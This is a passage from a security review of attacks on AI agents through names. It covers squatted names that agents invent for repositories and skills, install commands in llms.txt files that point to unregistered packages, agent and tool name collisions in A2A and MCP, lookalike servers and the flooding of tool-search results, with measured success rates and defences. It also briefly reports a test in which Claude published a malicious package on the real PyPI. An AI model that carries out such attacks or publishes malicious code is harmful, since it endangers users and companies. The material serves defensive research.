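These are the results when the resource tried to get the agent to run an attacker's program:

| Product and model | Fetched | Instructions succeeded | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
| Cursor, Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 30% |
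| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 11 | 45% |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| OpenClaw, Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 for each | 10 of 10 for each | 100% |

The first six are coding assistants that cloned a repository, and the others are personal assistants that installed a skill. Cursor CLI and Copilot Chat had similar overall rates but different weaknesses. Cursor CLI usually fetched the planted repository but ran the program in only about a third of those cases, while Copilot Chat fetched it less often but ran the program whenever it did. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate among the personal assistants because the model read the skill's scripts first and sometimes refused to run them.

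A second set of tests tried to make agents misuse their own tools, mainly to send the conversation to the researchers. The overall success rates were 20% against Cursor, 35% against Gemini CLI and 80% to 100% against the personal assistants. OpenClaw sent the conversation in all ten trials with GPT-5.4, despite the model's caution in other tests.

For the personal assistants, the overall rate is the product of rates from two separate experiments. The researchers measured fetching with harmless copies on ClawHub, then tested the harmful version on their own machine so that no outsider could install it. A rate of 80% therefore means eight fetches in ten tries in the first experiment and ten successes in ten in the second, not eight complete attacks.

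### How close the tests come to real attacks

The samples are small. Cursor's five successes in 20 trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 47% for the true rate, and ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. These intervals apply only to the tested request, and a different project or phrasing could change the result.

The researchers also chose targets they expected the attack to work on. Every trial with a coding assistant used the same recent project, for which most of the models favoured one unregistered address. Seven of the 14 skills had names containing a word that assistants tend to drop, and the other seven had display names that differed from their identifiers. The 90.7% is therefore not an estimate for an average skill on ClawHub.

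Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat read the planted instructions only after the user sent a harmless follow-up, such as a question about how to run the project. Most people who download a project would probably ask something similar. Other products read the instructions immediately, and Cline's default settings let the program run without the user's approval.

Yuan and colleagues tested installation only once, in an isolated copy of Claude Code. They published a harmless placeholder skill under a name that the agent often invented, then repeated the original request. The agent recommended the name again and, when told to install it, found the placeholder on GitHub and installed it. They did not measure how many real users would accept such a recommendation.

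Neither study tested whether a registry would have removed a malicious upload. ClawHub told Spira and colleagues that it scans skills and blocks harmful releases. They cite a report of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, so its checks have missed some. The report doesn't show that agents had invented any of those names.

Products have also changed. In January 2026, Cursor CLI with Gemini 3 Flash gave a wrong address for the test project in 65% to 75% of runs. By April, it searched first on almost every plain request to clone the project, and its error rate on those requests fell to 5.6%. It was still wrong in 90% of runs when a user asked it to print the clone command.

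The companies' replies, from February to May 2026, show how easily the problem can end up as no one's responsibility. GitHub said that creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI classed the report as outside their bug bounty programmes, and Google filed a bug for its product team. Cline said it would consider warnings, and ClawHub was considering several changes to names and installation. Any of them may have made changes since.

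OpenClaw closed the report because it trusts any skill the operator has installed. That rule is reasonable when the operator chose the skill, but in these tests the user asked for one skill and the assistant installed another. In the terms of the earlier sections, the user had put the requested skill in A, and the assistant resolved its name to a skill outside A.

There is little public evidence of real attacks. Churchill reports that an engineer at the software company Softjourn was one command away from installing a package that a coding agent had recommended. The agent had invented the name, and an attacker had registered it and added malicious code. The engineer checked the source by hand, found that the repository was a few days old with almost no downloads, and didn't install the package. This is a second-hand account of one incident. The downloads of `huggingface-cli` and the spread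 of `react-codeshift` are better evidence that invented names reach real systems, but in both cases a researcher registered the name first.

### Install commands that point to nothing

An agent can also request a nonexistent package without inventing the name, if a company's own documentation contains it. Many websites now publish a file called `llms.txt`, which describes the site for AI systems. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 such files and traces the convention to Jeremy Howard's September 2024 proposal. A plugin produced two thirds of the files, so some site owners may never have read their own.

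In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported on a scan of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The scan found 8,265 of these files. On about 2% of the domains, 120 in all, one file pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, names the researcher as Alon Hertz and adds that those 120 files contained 227 install commands.

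Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when installed. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company in under an hour, and a few dozen installations at other companies followed. The packages also logged which program had started each installation, and the log showed Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent. Unlike the tests of HalluSquatting, this experiment reached agents in companies that had not agreed to take part. It does not show how often agents follow such commands, because nobody knows how many read the files and installed nothing.

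TechRadar lists several possible reasons for the missing names, including renamed or abandoned packages, copying errors and documentation that a model made up. So a model may have invented some of the names when it wrote the documentation, but the agent that installs the package copies the name correctly from an apparently reliable source.

This makes some remedies for invented names useless. A better model will copy the command just as faithfully, and a web search may turn up the company's own documentation, which would seem to confirm the name. The company has to correct the page or register the name itself. TechRadar also recommends that agents stop treating documentation as instructions to execute, but considers this unlikely soon.

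AI models can also carry out this attack. The security company Sophos recounts an Anthropic test in which Claude found a document naming an unregistered Python package and published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI, where 15 outside systems downloaded it.

### Checking a name before the download

Asking the model whether a name is real does not work. Yuan and colleagues asked seven models whether real and invented skills existed. When judging their own recommendations, the models answered "no" to nearly every name, accepting only 10.0% of the real ones and rejecting about 91% of the invented ones. Their balanced accuracy, the average of these two figures, was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

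Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model repeats its mistake because the same tendencies affect how it generates a name and how it judges that name. This may be part of the reason, but models did hardly better on names that other models had invented, with a balanced accuracy of 53%. A simpler explanation is that a model cannot determine what a registry contains without access to it.

The researchers then tried several defences on four open-weight models with 2,000 prompts. In self-refinement, the model reviewed its own answer and removed any name it could not verify. In retrieval, software found the ten real skills whose descriptions best matched the request, and the model had to choose from that list:

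| Defence | Invented share of distinct names | Prompts with no skill named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 73.9% |
| Self-refinement | 33.2% | 87.4% |
| Retrieval | 3.2% | 68.0% |
| Retrieval and self-refinement | 2.7% | 79.4% |

Self-refinement mostly led the models to recommend fewer names. With Ministral-3 8B, it left 99.3% of prompts without a recommendation, and 65.0% of the distinct names the model still recommended were invented. Retrieval worked much better, although the models sometimes recommended names that weren't on the retrieved list. Ordinary code could remove those names by checking the final answer against the list.

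Retrieval did not make the recommendations reliable. Where a correct skill existed, the best system with retrieval named it for only 16.0% of prompts. Retrieval raised this rate for the two weaker models but lowered it from 16.5% to 10.0% for Qwen 3.5 9B and from 20.7% to 16.0% for Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B. The measure counts a different skill as a miss even if it would have worked. Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents become safer mainly by answering less, but with retrieval alone these models named a skill slightly more often than without it.

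A system can also require models to agree on a name before recommending it. Accepting only names that two configurations produced independently removed 92.8% of the invented names but kept just 44.8% of the real ones. An attacker could respond by focusing on invented names that several models share.

All of these tests checked whether a name existed, which stops being useful once an attacker has registered it. A retrieval index that copies a public registry will soon contain the attacker's skill too. Spira and colleagues saw this with three ClawHub skills whose documentation was in Chinese. When they searched for the skills in English, the substitutes they had registered ranked first, and the originals did not appear in the top ten.

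The agent therefore needs a list of approved skills that gives each one's name, publisher and version. Yuan and colleagues recommend using an authenticated index and refusing any name that does not lead to a specific skill file in it. A company could keep a small list for its own agents and require a person to approve anything new. The approval screen should show the publisher, the project's age and its number of downloads. The last two exposed the package at Softjourn. Age is only a weak signal, since an attacker can register a name and wait.

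Registries can protect users who have no such list. They could reserve the names that models invent most often, so that nobody can publish under them, or redirect each one to the skill the user probably meant. Reserving a fairly short list of names would cover many of Sonnet 4.6's repeated inventions. But most invented names came from only one configuration, and new models will invent others. ClawHub told Spira and colleagues that it was considering reserved names, stricter checks on similar identifiers and a verification step before installation.

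For repositories, Spira and colleagues propose that the agent's software require a search before any download, instead of letting the model decide whether to search. This would have prevented most of the wrong addresses in their tests. They also suggest that GitHub could forbid two owners from using the same repository name, but that would interfere with forks, which are copies of other developers' projects and normally keep the original name. It would be less disruptive for the agent to show the full address and ask the user to confirm it whenever the user gave only the project's name.

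## Agents and tools that share a name

When two agents or tools share a name, a calling agent can write an authorised name correctly and still send its request to the wrong recipient, because the software that resolves the name silently picks one of the two. This happens after the model has written the name, so an attacker doesn't have to manipulate the model.

The best-documented cases involve agents that send work to other agents. In April 2025, Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents describe themselves and send each other tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured description that includes its name and abilities. The program that coordinates the agents, called the host, downloads the cards and makes each agent available locally, often as a tool that the host's model can call.

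The online shop might run such a host. The shop's accounts department has an agent called `payments`, which pays refunds. The shop has also admitted a delivery partner's agent, which answers questions about parcels, and the partner renames that agent `payments`. The shop's model now sends a refund request to `payments`.

If the host uses first-match resolution, it searches a list and stops at the first agent with that name. If it uses last-registration resolution, it keeps one entry per name, and each new agent overwrites any earlier one. The recipient depends on the order in which the agents joined:

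| Order of registration | First match | Last registration |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's agent, then partner's | Shop's agent | Partner's agent |
| Partner's agent, then shop's | Partner's agent | Shop's agent |

Changing the rule only changes which order is dangerous. The partner can also exploit normalisation. If the host converts names to lower case after checking for exact duplicates, the partner can call its agent `Payments`, which passes the check and then becomes `payments`. The host then picks the recipient by one of the two rules, as before.

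The shop authorised only the accounts department's `payments` agent. If a refund request reaches the partner's agent, also called `payments`, it breaks the security condition from the first section, even though the log shows the right name.

### Seven A2A implementations

Kumar (2026), in *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems*, a September study by an independent security researcher, found this flaw in seven open-source implementations from six organisations. Each test used a pinned revision, meaning one fixed version of the source code, so later versions may behave differently. The implementations used the agent's name in different ways:

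| Implementation | What the agent's name became | Treatment of a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Google ADK for Python | Local agent name | Warning, then first match |
| Google ADK for TypeScript | Normalised local agent name | First match |
| BeeAI Framework | Name of a tool that hands over a task | First match |
| UiPath LangChain | Name of a generated tool | Later agent replaces earlier one |
| Mozilla Any-Agent | Name of a generated tool | Later agent replaces earlier one |
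| AutoDev | Key in a table of connections | Later agent replaces earlier one |
| Solace Agent Mesh | Registry key and message route | Both agents share one route |

For the first six frameworks, Kumar gave a trusted agent and an attacker's agent the same name, requested that name and recorded which agent's connection the framework used. The agents were local stand-ins, either objects that recorded calls or small servers on the test machine. All six selected the attacker's agent and never contacted the trusted one. Kumar calls this wrong-peer dispatch.

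Solace Agent Mesh sends messages through a broker, a server that holds them in queues until a recipient collects them. The software derived each agent's route from its name, so both agents had the same route. Kumar did not run a production broker but confirmed that the software published a request to the shared route. Depending on the queue's type and permissions, the attacker's agent might intercept the request, wait as a standby or block delivery.

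Kumar also tested A2A's own sample code, which had the same flaw. When the attacker's agent had a different name, the request went to the trusted agent again, and rejecting duplicate names stopped the request. This is good evidence that the shared name caused the misrouting. The evidence is less complete for UiPath and BeeAI because Kumar didn't run a matching test with distinct names on them.

Seven out of seven is not a failure rate, because Kumar kept only implementations that had the flaw. Nor does it mean that an outsider could attack seven live products. An attack on confidentiality or integrity needs all five of these conditions:

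1. The host, registry or broker has admitted both agents to the same system.
2. The attacker controls the name of one of them, either as its owner or by compromising it.
3. The resolution rule favours the attacker's agent, or the attacker can read from the shared route.
4. A user, workflow or model later selects the recipient by that name.
5. The trusted agent may receive data or do things that the attacker's agent may not.

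The delivery partner meets the first condition because the shop invited it in. A stranger would meet it only if the host accepts agents from an open marketplace. If the host always sends refunds to a fixed address, the fourth condition fails and the duplicate name does no harm.

In Google's frameworks, the risk from shared names depends heavily on whether an attacker can get an agent admitted. Kumar's tests supplied the duplicate local names by hand, and a developer who did the same would be misusing the software. Google's registry helpers can also take the local name from an Agent Card, which would let an attacker choose it. But Kumar did not show that an agent with few privileges could add or change the necessary record in a real Google Cloud project.

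### What reached the wrong agent

Kumar separates four outcomes that a report of a name collision could easily run together:

| Outcome | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted message | The attacker's agent receives a task meant for the trusted one and may answer it | Shown in six implementations; conditional in Solace |
| Transferred credential | A secret specific to the trusted agent reaches the attacker's agent | Not observed |
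| Transferred authority | The attacker's agent receives a delegated identity or token, or direct use of the trusted agent's tools | No tools transferred; a delegated identity or token is possible in Solace |
| Later execution | The attacker's reply influences a later decision to run one of the host's tools | Data path shown in two implementations |

A diverted message can do a lot of damage by itself. A refund request might contain a customer's name, order and bank details. The partner's agent could also reply that it had paid the refund, and the shop's model might pass this on to the customer.

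No credential specific to the trusted agent reached the attacker's agent in the tested client bindings, the connections that link an agent to its address and settings. The host usually selected the attacker's whole connection, including its settings, instead of combining the trusted agent's credentials with the attacker's address. The evidence is weaker for BeeAI, which rebuilt the selected agent without its original connection settings, and for the AutoDev path, which had no setting for per-agent credentials. Neither result shows what would happen in a host that attaches credentials by name. UiPath used a credential shared across the host, and Kumar did not show that it reached the attacker's agent.

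Solace's software attaches the caller's configuration, which may include an identity, permissions or tokens, to each request. The attacker's agent would get these only if the operator had put them in the configuration and the broker let that agent read the message.

In the tests of later execution, UiPath and BeeAI passed the attacker's reply to a model that also had access to one of the host's tools. A script stood in for the model and chose the tool. The tests show that hostile text can reach the step where a model chooses a tool, but not how often a real model would obey the text or whether an approval rule would stop the tool call. Kumar therefore recommends scoring the severity of each deployment separately.

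### Reject, rename or route by identity

Kumar also examined seven implementations in which a duplicate name did not silently redirect a request:

| Approach | Implementations |
|---|---|
| Reject duplicates | Microsoft Semantic Kernel for .NET, Microsoft Agent Framework for Python, Strands Agents SDK for TypeScript |
| Use local names set explicitly, and reject duplicates | Google ADK for Java, Google ADK for Go |
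| Add a suffix to later duplicates | python-a2a |
| Route by an identifier that the operator controls | Agno |

Google's framework is safe in two languages and vulnerable in two others, so the protocol cannot be the whole explanation. A2A describes the name as human-readable and, in the revision that Kumar examined, provides no stable agent identifier. That leaves a gap, but the protocol doesn't specify that hosts should route by name. Its sample code routed by name in at least six places, and the practice spread. A search for the exact line returned 100 files from 83 public repositories. Many were forks or tutorials, so this is not a count of vulnerable products.

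Rejecting duplicate names is the simplest fix for an existing host. The host must check for duplicates after normalisation, as Strands does, or `Payments` will get past the check. A warning is not enough if the host continues with the ambiguous name, as Google's Python version did. Rejection does let an attacker cause a nuisance, because the host may refuse the shop's own agent if the partner registers `payments` first. Someone must then sort out the conflict, but that is much better than sending refunds to the partner.

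Adding a suffix, as in `payments` and `payments_2`, stops one agent from overwriting the other, but the names then depend on the order of registration. If the partner's agent joins first after a restart, it gets the plain name, and an old workflow that sends refunds to `payments` reaches the partner. Kumar also thinks suffixed names may be unstable and prefers an authenticated identifier.

To route by stable identity, the host gives the accounts agent an identifier, such as `agent-17`, when the operator admits it, and records the agent's address or signing key. Workflows and permissions then refer to `agent-17`, while `payments` is only a label for people and models to read. If the partner changes its label, the route stays the same.

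The identifier must be tied to something the attacker does not control. *AgentCard* (2026), an Internet-Draft separate from the A2A standard, gives each agent a display name and a unique `agent_id` that the agent generates partly at random. Randomness prevents accidental duplicates, but it can't by itself stop an attacker from copying a published identifier. The host still has to check that the agent using `agent-17` has the expected address or key, and refuse unexpected changes to either. If there is a broker, its queue must also use the stable identifier.

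A model choosing between two agents that are both labelled `payments` cannot tell which one the operator meant. The operator should therefore give them distinct local labels, such as `pay_refund` and `track_parcel`, and the host should map each label to one identifier.

### The same tool name on two MCP servers

The same confusion can arise with MCP, where two servers may each offer `search`. The July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol recommends that clients combining several servers distinguish duplicate tool names, for instance by prefixing a server identifier, and not rely on the name a server gives itself. The rules for tool names in the November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), did not include this advice. Because the advice is not mandatory, a client can follow the standard and still have collisions.

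A prefix turns two tools called `search` into `orders_search` and `web_search`. Some frameworks leave adding prefixes to the developer. Agno's *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments* (2025) announced an optional prefix for each server and recommended it for anyone using more than one server. Agno routes A2A requests by a stable identifier, but a developer who forgets to set the MCP prefix may still have two tools with the same name.

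Prefixes can also collide. WeKnora, a framework for searching and understanding documents, joined the service name and tool name with underscores. MITRE's *CVE-2026-30856* (2026) records that this convention was ambiguous and let a malicious server replace a legitimate tool with its own. The attacker could redirect the model's work and extract private context. Version 0.3.0 fixed the flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-30856* (2026) rates at 5.9 out of 10 for severity.

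It is easy to see how joining names can go wrong:

service `shop` + tool `admin_refund` → `mcp_shop_admin_refund`

service `shop_admin` + tool `refund` → `mcp_shop_admin_refund`

The two servers have different names, and so do the two tools, but the combined names are identical. A client can avoid this by storing the server's identifier and the tool's name as separate fields. If the model needs a single string, the client can generate a unique label and keep a table that maps it back to the pair.

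The same rule should cover tools built into the application, such as its own file reader. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends that clients identify a tool by both its origin and its name, so that an outside server cannot replace a built-in tool.

Even when a tool's name is unique, a server can change the definition behind it after the user has approved the tool. The paper therefore recommends that clients store a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved definition, and ask the user again if it changes. This detects a new description or schema, but not a change to the server's code that leaves both untouched.

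Conversely, a tool's name can remain in the conversation history after the tool is gone. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) tested Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop. They found that when a model requested such a tool, the application still tried to invoke it. They attribute this to applications not independently checking the model's output. If a client reuses the old name for a new tool, it could therefore send a request meant for the old tool to the new one.

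*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem by counting calls that run on the wrong provider's server under different resolution rules. This is more useful than counting duplicate names, since a duplicate is harmless if the client always keeps track of which server each tool is on.

### Lookalike servers in public registries

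Even a client that tracks its servers correctly can connect to the wrong one if the user installed a lookalike. Li and Gao give the example of a server called `github-mcp` that someone could mistake for `github`. They collected 67,057 servers from six public registries and found widespread weaknesses in how registries check ownership. In some cases, an attacker could take over an abandoned or redirected link, so that an old registry entry led to the attacker's code. Users could then install the attacker's server even if they copied the correct name from the correct page.

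UpGuard (2026), a security company, looked for signs that people confuse server names. It examined 18,000 Claude Code settings files in public GitHub repositories and found misspelled server names, along with many that differed only in capitals or separators. It then searched four registries for unverified servers that used any of 43 brand names taken from verified servers. It found between 3 and 15 of these for each official server, and they made up 10–16% of all servers in the registries it studied. In one search for HubSpot, a maker of sales software, only one of nine remote servers came from HubSpot, and all nine were receiving traffic.

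UpGuard has a commercial interest in the threat, since the same article promotes its products for detecting brand impersonation. Its figures show that attackers have an opportunity, but not that they have used it. A server with "HubSpot" in its name may be an honest project by a HubSpot customer, and UpGuard does not identify any of the lookalikes as malicious. The misspelled settings are also weak evidence that users installed the wrong server, because a command or web address determines which server an application starts, and the name beside it may be just a label.

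The registries differ greatly in how much they check servers. UpGuard counted 57 servers in GitHub's curated registry and more than 17,000 in MCP.so, where it found the criteria for an "official" label vague. On Smithery, only 8% of a sample of 847 servers had the official badge. Smithery's most used GitHub server ran code from an individual's account, so anyone who took over that account could change the code thousands of developers were using without changing the server's name.

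### Control over registration

The official MCP Registry, still in preview, ties server names to their publishers. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, publishing under a name such as `io.github.alice/weather-server` requires control of the GitHub account `alice`, and publishing under one that begins with `com.example/` requires control of `example.com`. Model Context Protocol now requires anyone publishing for a GitHub organisation to be an owner of it, so ordinary members cannot overwrite its servers.

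This prevents an outsider from publishing under HubSpot's verified domain, but not from registering a similar domain and publishing there. The user has to know which domain is correct, and an application that displays only `weather-server` hides the verified part of the name. The registry's check also doesn't establish that a server is safe, because the registry leaves code scanning to package registries and marketplaces.

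A company can go further and decide which servers its agents may find at all. Narajala, Huang and Habler (2025), in *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting*, propose a registry in which only administrators can add tools and agents. (They use "tool squatting" for any deceptive registration or description of a tool, which is broader than registering a name in advance.) A request would go through four steps:

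1. An administrator approves a tool and registers its address, description and version under a unique `tool_id`.
2. An agent proves its own identity and requests access to that `tool_id`.
3. The registry checks the agent's list of permitted tools and the company's policies.
4. If both permit the request, the registry issues a short-lived credential for that tool, and the agent uses it to call the tool's address.

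In this design, the delivery partner could not add a second `payments` tool without an administrator's approval, and the credential's short life would limit the damage if it leaked. But the host must choose the address using the same `tool_id` it used to obtain the credential. If the host obtained a credential for the shop's payment tool and then looked up the address by the name `payments`, it could send that credential to the partner. Following Kumar's advice to settle the recipient's identity before attaching any authority helps prevent this mistake.

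The proposal also includes a trust score based on a tool's version, known vulnerabilities and maintenance, but Narajala and colleagues leave the formula for later work. Such a score could help with outdated software, but a newly written malicious tool could score well because it may have no known vulnerabilities.

Narajala and colleagues describe a possible implementation but did not test the registry against attacks. They also assume a trustworthy administrator, although one of their two examples of tool squatting involves a rogue administrator who registers a malicious code scanner. Requiring two people to approve each registration, which they mention as an option, would make that attack harder. It would also slow down every legitimate addition, and a developer tired of waiting may connect a server from a public registry instead.

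## Agents that search for tools while they work

An agent connected to several large servers can have hundreds of tools, too many to describe in every request. Many agents therefore start with a short list and search for more tools when a task needs them. Each search adds to L, the set of listed tools, so a tool can become listed during a task without anyone authorising it.

According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the tool definitions from a typical set of five servers, including GitHub and Slack, take up about 55,000 tokens before Claude does any work. Having Claude search for tools instead of loading every definition typically cuts this by more than 85%. Claude also becomes worse at choosing the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50.

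### From a query to a call

In Anthropic's version, a search works like this:

1. The developer sends every tool definition with the request but marks most of them as deferred. The model initially sees only the search tool and any tools that the developer did not defer.
2. The model writes a query, such as "change delivery address".
3. A retriever, which is software that compares the query with the tools' names, descriptions and arguments, returns the best matches. By default it returns up to five, from a catalogue of as many as 10,000 deferred tools.
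4. The API adds the full definitions of those tools to the model's context, the text that the model can read.
5. The model writes an ordinary call to one of them, and the dispatcher runs it.

The listed set therefore changes after each search:

L after the search = L before the search ∪ {tools that the search returned}

Anthropic's retriever matches text patterns or keywords. Developers can replace it with one that uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that a query can match a tool description that shares no words with it.

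OpenAI's *Tool search* describes two kinds of search. In hosted search, OpenAI searches the tools that the developer declared in the request. In client-executed search, the application does the lookup and can return tools that were not in the original request. OpenAI treats this as an advanced option and advises developers to expose only trusted tool definitions.

With both providers, a tool stays available in later turns once a search has loaded it. A tool loaded for a harmless question is therefore still listed when the agent later reads a hostile web page. OpenAI lets developers remove a loaded tool by editing the stored search result, but this invalidates the cached prompt from the edit onward, which makes the next request slower and more expensive.

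### A tool that arrives on Tuesday

Suppose the online shop connects its agent to a parcel carrier's MCP server. On Monday, the operator reviews the server's two tools, finds them harmless and approves the server. On Tuesday, the carrier adds a third tool, which changes a parcel's delivery address. A customer then asks the agent to send a parcel to a different place:

| Time | Tools that a search can find | Listed tools | Operator's decision |
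|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, after the review | `track_parcel`, `book_pickup` | The search tool | Approves the server |
| Tuesday, after the carrier's update | `track_parcel`, `book_pickup`, `redirect_parcel` | The search tool | None |
| Tuesday, after the agent's search | `track_parcel`, `book_pickup`, `redirect_parcel` | The search tool, `redirect_parcel` | None |

The agent calls `redirect_parcel`, and the carrier changes the address. If the customer is really a thief who typed somebody else's order number, the thief gets the parcel. The carrier needn't have meant any harm, and the agent used search as its developer intended.

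Changes like this are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers. Developers most often added tools or rewrote descriptions, and by the latest versions they had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

### How the client learns of a change

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can send clients a `notifications/tools/list_changed` message when its list of tools changes. The message does not name the tools that changed, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, clients receive these messages only if they opt in, according to the protocol's release post.

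The other way is an expiry time, which servers must now attach to every tool list. McCaffrey (2026) calls it a freshness hint in *TTL for List Results*, the proposal that introduced it. Once the time passes, the client should fetch the list again when it next needs it. With the five-minute expiry in the proposal's example, `redirect_parcel` could become searchable within minutes of the carrier's update, even if the server sent no notification.

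Both mechanisms keep the list current without requiring a decision about whether to accept a new tool. A cautious client could use them to compare the new list with the approved one and hold back any new or changed tool until someone has reviewed it.

Freezing the list would break legitimate servers. *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes servers that offer only a `login` tool at first and add the user's own tools after login. If the client ignores the notification that the list has changed, the user has to restart the session after logging in. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol rules out some of these designs by requiring that the list not change as a side effect of another request.

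### Approving a server, a tool or a version

Whether the call to `redirect_parcel` was authorised depends on what exactly the operator approved on Monday:

| What the operator approved | The server adds `redirect_parcel` | The description of `track_parcel` changes | Only the code behind `track_parcel` changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Each tool, by server and name | Held for review | Permitted | Permitted |
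| Each tool's exact definition | Held for review | Held for review | Permitted |

Approving a whole server is the easiest option, and documentation can encourage it. An example in Anthropic's Agent SDK documentation connects to a remote MCP server with many tools, uses a wildcard to approve them all in advance and turns on tool search. With these settings, the shop would have authorised `redirect_parcel` before the tool existed. That is reasonable if the operator trusts the carrier with anything it might add, but an operator who reviewed two tools probably did not intend it.

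Approving a tool by name allows a "rug pull", in which a server changes the tool after someone has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, states that current clients do not alert users when a definition changes. MCP's tool definitions also have no version field, so a client that approves specific versions must create its own identifier, such as the hash described in the previous section.

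Pinning the server's software version does not reliably catch the code changes that such a hash misses. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began responding differently although the version numbers had not changed. The paper proposes recording a tool's responses at approval and comparing them with new ones before use. In a test with substituted tools, this reduced the tasks with corrupted results from 15 of 16 to nine. The comparison can't detect a tool that responds as before but also sends the user's data elsewhere.

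Reviewing every change may be less work than it sounds. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 89 days. On a typical day, 1.47% of server records changed, and about 0.2% got a new description. A company with 50 servers that changed at these rates would see about 22 record changes a month, including about three new descriptions. Most companies would see fewer, because three quarters of the servers never changed and the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. However, Bharti measured the registry's short summaries of servers, not the tool lists that the servers send to clients, so the number of tool changes could be quite different.

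### Filling the search results

A search returns only a few tools, so an attacker can hide the legitimate ones by taking all the places. Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, tested this on retrievers that use embeddings. Their attacker publishes many tools whose descriptions resemble a certain kind of request. If the search returns k tools, no legitimate tool appears when:

distance from the request to the k-th closest attacker's tool < distance from the request to the closest legitimate tool

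Here, distance is the difference in meaning between two texts, as measured by their embeddings.

The attacker can publish hundreds of tools in an open catalogue and choose their names and descriptions. It has examples of the requests it wants to capture and its own embedding model to stand in for the victim's, but it does not know which retriever the victim uses, what the searches return or which legitimate tools exist. An LLM writes candidate descriptions, and a selection step keeps those that cover the most requests.

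Jawad and Brunel used two research catalogues and ten kinds of task for each, such as route planning and email validation. They built the attack for each task from 100 requests and tested it on 50 others. The search returned five tools, and GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini or GPT-4o-mini chose among them:

| Catalogue | Legitimate tools | Inserted tools, on average | Only attacker's tools in the top five | Model chose an attacker's tool |
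|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool | 199 | 171 | 97.2% | 99.0–99.6% |
| ToolBench | 11,759 | 145 | 91% | 94.6–96.1% |

The 145 tools inserted into ToolBench make up about 1.2% of the catalogue. Adding more tools was not enough by itself, since 200 inserted tools with untargeted descriptions captured at most 1% of the requests. In a test with small numbers of well-chosen tools, five captured 64%.

The figure of 145 appears to be an average per task, so it would give the attacker control over one kind of request, not the whole catalogue. These tests also used the same model for the attacker's stand-in and the victim's retriever. When the two models differed, 30 inserted tools still captured 89% to 96% of requests, though they filled the whole top five less often.

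The results for 30 tools on ToolBench are also inconsistent. In one set of tests, attackers' tools filled the top five for 84% of requests, but the breakdown by task averages 41%, ranging from 16% for financial requests to 72% for air quality. The model chose an attacker's tool for about 92% of requests in the first and 79% in the second, a smaller difference.

The three models are now old, but even a better model could not choose a legitimate tool that the search had left out. It could search again or decline to call any tool, as GPT-4o did in 7.0% of cases. A second search in different words might well return the attacker's tools too, since rewording the request hardly changed how often the attack succeeded.

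Jawad and Brunel tested six defences with 100 inserted tools:

| Defence | Only attacker's tools in the top five | GPT-4o chose an attacker's tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Filter for prompt injection | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Keyword search combined with embeddings | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Reordering for variety | 40.2% | 74.6% |
| Ranking partly by reputation | 56.2% | 68.8% |
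| At most two results per publisher | 0% | 41.4% |

The injection filter had no effect because the descriptions contained no instructions, only plausible claims about what a tool does. The limit on each publisher worked best, but the test gave the attacker only one account. With three accounts, the attacker could fill all five places again. The reputation test favoured the defence because it gave every legitimate tool a perfect score and all the attacker's tools low ones.

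Removing near-duplicates works better against a cruder attack, which floods a catalogue with near-copies of the right tool. *Your Agent Can't Read the Code It's Running*, a researcher's account of a framework called LLMCert-T, reports that this attack pushed the right tool out of the results in 89% of cases. On real tool specifications, removing the copies raised the guaranteed minimum accuracy from 0.18 to 0.42. Even when the researchers forced the right tool into the results, the models chose a wrong one more than half the time.

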